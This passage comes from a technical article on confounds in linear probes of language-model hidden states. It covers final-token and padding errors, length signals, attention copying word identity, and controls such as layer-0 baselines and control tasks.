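Vicidomini also asked whether one direction captures everything a linear probe can read about truth. For each pair i, let dᵢ be the state of the true statement minus the state of the false one. The single direction is the unit vector v that maximises

Σ (v·dᵢ)²

Swapping true and false within a pair only flips the sign of dᵢ, and squaring removes the sign. The method therefore needs labels only to decide which end of v means "true". If an ordinary linear probe has a much higher AUROC than v, some of the readable information lies outside v.

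| Measure, averaged over models | With a full stop | Without a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at layer 0 | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| AUROC of the linear probe minus AUROC of the single direction | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Without the full stop, truth seemed to need only one direction in every model. Vicidomini attributes this to the final word, arguing that it occupies a single direction of the embedding space. That explanation doesn't fit the layer-0 result well. If one direction of the embeddings separated the words that end true statements from those that end false ones, the AUROC at layer 0 should have been far above 0.534.

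Alternatively, the state at the final word may strongly reflect how well the word fits what came before, and this signal may happen to lie mostly along one direction. Adding the full stop changes both which token the probe reads and where in the sentence it reads. To separate these effects, a researcher could keep reading the final word but use a dataset in which each final word ends as many true statements as false ones.

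The directions found with and without the full stop had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. Two random directions in a space with over a thousand dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so these two have something in common, although Vicidomini describes the change as an almost complete rotation. A probe trained on one kind of ending still may not work on the other.

The layer-0 test also can't show whether differences in later layers come from the words. Vicidomini computed separate directions for 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship and official language, and found that all 528 cosines between them were 1.0000 at layer 0. The paper concludes that the model's layers build the differences between these directions. But when the token read is always the same full stop, every dᵢ at layer 0 is zero, so no direction stands out and the software presumably returned the same default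 vector 33 times. The identical cosines therefore confirm only that the token was the same.

A comparison at an early layer is more informative. There, the patterns of cosines in two different models had an average correlation of only 0.027. At the layers where truth was easiest to read, the correlation was 0.554 higher on average.

### Plus signs instead of numbers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, applied the same idea to arithmetic. They gave models sums such as "13 + 24 + 41 =" and tested whether the hidden states contain the running total, which is 37 by the second plus sign. They read only the states at the operators, because a state at a number also represents that number.

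A probe at "24" could predict the total fairly well from that number alone, even if the model had not added anything. If two numbers are drawn independently from the same range, each has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with their sum. The plus sign is the same token in every problem, so its identity can't help a probe predict the total.

The probes on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted one of ten possible totals, so chance accuracy was 10%. The table gives the best accuracy in each of two ranges of layers.

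| Token read | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 75% | 37% |

The probes can therefore decode the total at the operators. But they had a hidden layer, so if attention had copied 13 and 24 to the plus sign, a probe might have added them itself.

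Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses information from an operator by blocking all tokens after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, while still letting them attend to the plus sign. On sums of two to ten one-digit numbers, the model kept some of its accuracy but did clearly worse than usual. A model that had lost the first digit could still guess it about one time in nine, so the remaining accuracy has to be compared with that rate. The running total at the first plus sign is just the first number, so success in this test would show that the operator passes on a copied number, not that it stores a computed sum.

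### When one class is longer

In a text of T tokens, the last token is at position T. If its state encodes its position, a probe there can read the length of the text. Suppose every true statement has eight tokens and every false one has nine. The probe could then classify every statement correctly from length alone.

Some of the evidence that closing tokens encode position comes from BERT, an encoder that adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes to predict the number of words in a sentence from the average of its token states. Accuracy fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last. To see which tokens the prediction depended on, they multiplied each state by the gradient of the probe's output:

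contribution of token t = (∂y/∂h̄)·h_t

Here y is the probe's output and h̄ is the average state. In the higher layers, the full stop and the marker that ends BERT's input contributed most. When Mohebbi and colleagues plotted individual states, those at closing tokens were still arranged partly by position, but those at "the" and "and" were not.

Many current language models don't add a position vector to the embedding, so the result may not apply directly to them. However, it is easy to train a probe on any model to predict the length of the text so far.

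A pooled vector can reveal length even if no single state encodes position. Let f be the state at the first token and m the average of the other states. The average over the whole text is then

h̄ = m + (f − m) / T

The second term depends on T. Suppose the first token is the same start marker in every text and scores 100 along some direction, while all other tokens score 0. A 10-token text averages 10 and a 20-token text averages 5. Any fixed block of template tokens included in the average has the same effect.

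The researcher can remove this signal by matching the two classes by number of tokens. Matching by number of words is not enough, because the tokenizer may split "planet" and a rarer word into different numbers of tokens. Vicidomini made statements false by replacing a word instead of inserting "not", partly because an extra word would have shifted every later position.

A second check is to train a classifier on length or position alone. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did this for probes that recognise reasoning operations in Qwen3-8B. Position alone gave an AUROC of 0.718, the words alone gave 0.849, and averaged hidden states gave 0.937. The hidden states improved the result, but the words alone were enough for most of the improvement over chance.

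### Padding in a batch of two prompts

Models usually process several texts at once, in a rectangular array. Texts of different lengths don't fit, so software fills the gaps with padding tokens and supplies an attention mask, which marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. Suppose a batch contains one prompt of eight tokens and one of five. The longer prompt fills indexes 0 to 7. The shorter one, with tokens S1 to S5, can be padded on either side:

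| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | pad | pad | pad |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left padding | pad | pad | pad | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct position numbers | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Python, index −1 means the last entry, here index 7. With right padding, this selects the last real token of the longer prompt but a padding token of the shorter one. The mistake is easy to miss because the padding token can attend to S1 to S5, so its state may contain information about the prompt, and a probe may work reasonably well at this unintended position.

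The mistake also creates a false signal if prompts in one class tend to be shorter. Suppose all prompts end in the same template token, and padding follows 80% of the harmless prompts but only 20% of the harmful ones. At layer 0, a probe can only tell the template token from padding. If it scores padding as harmless, it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Another 32% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Reading the template token in every prompt would give 0.500, so the layer-0 test exposes the error.

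The obvious correction, counting the ones in the mask and subtracting one, fails with left padding. It gives index 4 for both padding sides, which is S5 with right padding but S2 with left padding. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the last index where the mask is 1, which is correct for both sides.

Right padding is harmless in a causal model if the hidden states are read at the correct index. The padding comes after S5, so it can't affect the states at S1 to S5 even if the attention mask is missing. With left padding, index −1 always gives S5, but the real tokens come after the padding and can attend to it if the mask is missing.

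In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put 1 to 128 padding tokens before prompts and had ten chat models process them as real input. They then computed the cosine between the states with and without the padding, averaged over layers. The states changed most in the two Llama 2 models and in two small Qwen models. The difference-in-means direction for refusal changed in much the same way. Harmful and harmless prompts separated slightly less well in most models, but the separation had no clear relationship with the number of padding tokens.

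Himelstein and colleagues gave every prompt the same number of padding tokens at each setting. In an ordinary batch, shorter prompts get more padding, so leaving it unmasked would change their states more and give the probe another signal of prompt length.

Wrong position numbers can do the same even when the mask is correct. If the software numbers the shorter prompt's tokens 3 to 7 instead of 0 to 4, a model such as GPT-2 adds the wrong position vectors to their embeddings. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that left padding preserves the real tokens' relative positions. Shifting them all by three therefore makes no difference, apart from rounding, in a model whose attention depends only on the distance between tokens.

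Pooling needs the mask too. The average for the shorter prompt should cover only its five real states, and including the padding would add three meaningless ones. Running some prompts one at a time without padding is a simple check for all of these errors. The states should match those from the batch, apart from small rounding differences.

### What a fixed token can still contain

Probing at a shared full stop keeps the word's own embedding out of the probed token, but attention can still copy the word's identity there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder models, two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. Part of the argument is that an attention head could attend from the last token to the first position where the prompts differ and copy the identity of the token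 there.

After "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", the states at the full stop will differ even if the model represents nothing about truth. In principle, each state identifies the whole prompt, but the recovery method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position of a layer. They left recovery from the last state alone to future work. Their proof also doesn't show that a linear probe could detect the difference.

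Two measurements suggest that word identity has a lasting influence. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify each token from its own state. The probes worked well in early layers, worst around the middle of the model, and somewhat better in later layers. They also compared texts in groups of three: an original, a paraphrase, and a text that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A layer succeeded if its representations of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the third text.

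Failures occurred at every depth and were most frequent in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to read. Wording can therefore still affect the state even when a token-identity probe scores low. On one of the two datasets, last-token states consistently did worse than averages over all tokens in the ordinary language models. But distance between states is a cruder measure than a trained probe, because a probe can ignore directions that reflect wording.

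A researcher can measure the copied information directly by training a second probe at the full stop to predict the preceding word. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, training one probe for the abstract rule behind a sequence and another for the identity of the last visible token.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Rules out | Does not rule out |
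|---|---|---|
| Same final token in both classes | The embedding of the probed token | Words copied there by attention |
| AUROC of 0.500 at layer 0 | Different tokens at the reading position, including padding | Any signal that arrives through attention |
| Better performance than a classifier that sees only the words | Vocabulary as the whole explanation | Simple combinations of words that the classifier can't represent |
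| Equal token counts | Length | Differences in wording |
| Test statements with new final words | Memorised final words | Traits shared by similar words |
| Low accuracy on a control task | Easy memorisation of words by this probe | Length, topic and other signals |

A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in a text but not their order. It is most useful as a baseline for probes when the test texts have misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that classify which capabilities a query requires. On the label that the wording was meant to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text, including one based on sentence embeddings. Beating a bag-of-words classifier shows less when the task is to separate true statements from false ones, because truth often depends on a combination,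 such as a city and its country, which a linear bag-of-words classifier can't represent.

Vicidomini put both statements of a pair in the same fold, so the probe never trained on one and tested on the other. But the same final word could still appear in different pairs on both sides of the split. If a language name ended mostly true statements in training, the probe could use that name to label statements as true in testing. A stricter split would put all statements with the same final word on the same side.

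A probe that reads only the final word can pass a shuffled-label test, because shuffling breaks any link between final words and labels. Vicidomini ran such a test by swapping true and false at random within pairs and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer. On 45 pairs, the shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.938 for the real labels. The comparison shows how much of a result could come from picking the best layer by luck.

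Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word, and it can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. They defined

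selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was hardly better on the real task but much better at memorising. The probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because words are easier to recognise there. A difference in accuracy between two token positions could have the same explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that when selectivity is low, the researcher can't tell whether the probe succeeded by a shortcut.

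*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still uses this method, combining random tags for each word with a layer-0 baseline. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control in which every word has one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. The two tasks that selectivity compares then differ in ambiguity as well as in whether their labels are random.

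*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. This makes selectivity a poor measure of the probe alone, but it is useful for checking a reading position. To test a full stop, a researcher can give each final word a random label, train a probe on the full stops after those words, and test it on new sentences that end in the same words. If the probe predicts the random labels better than chance, the full stop's state contains information about which word came before it.
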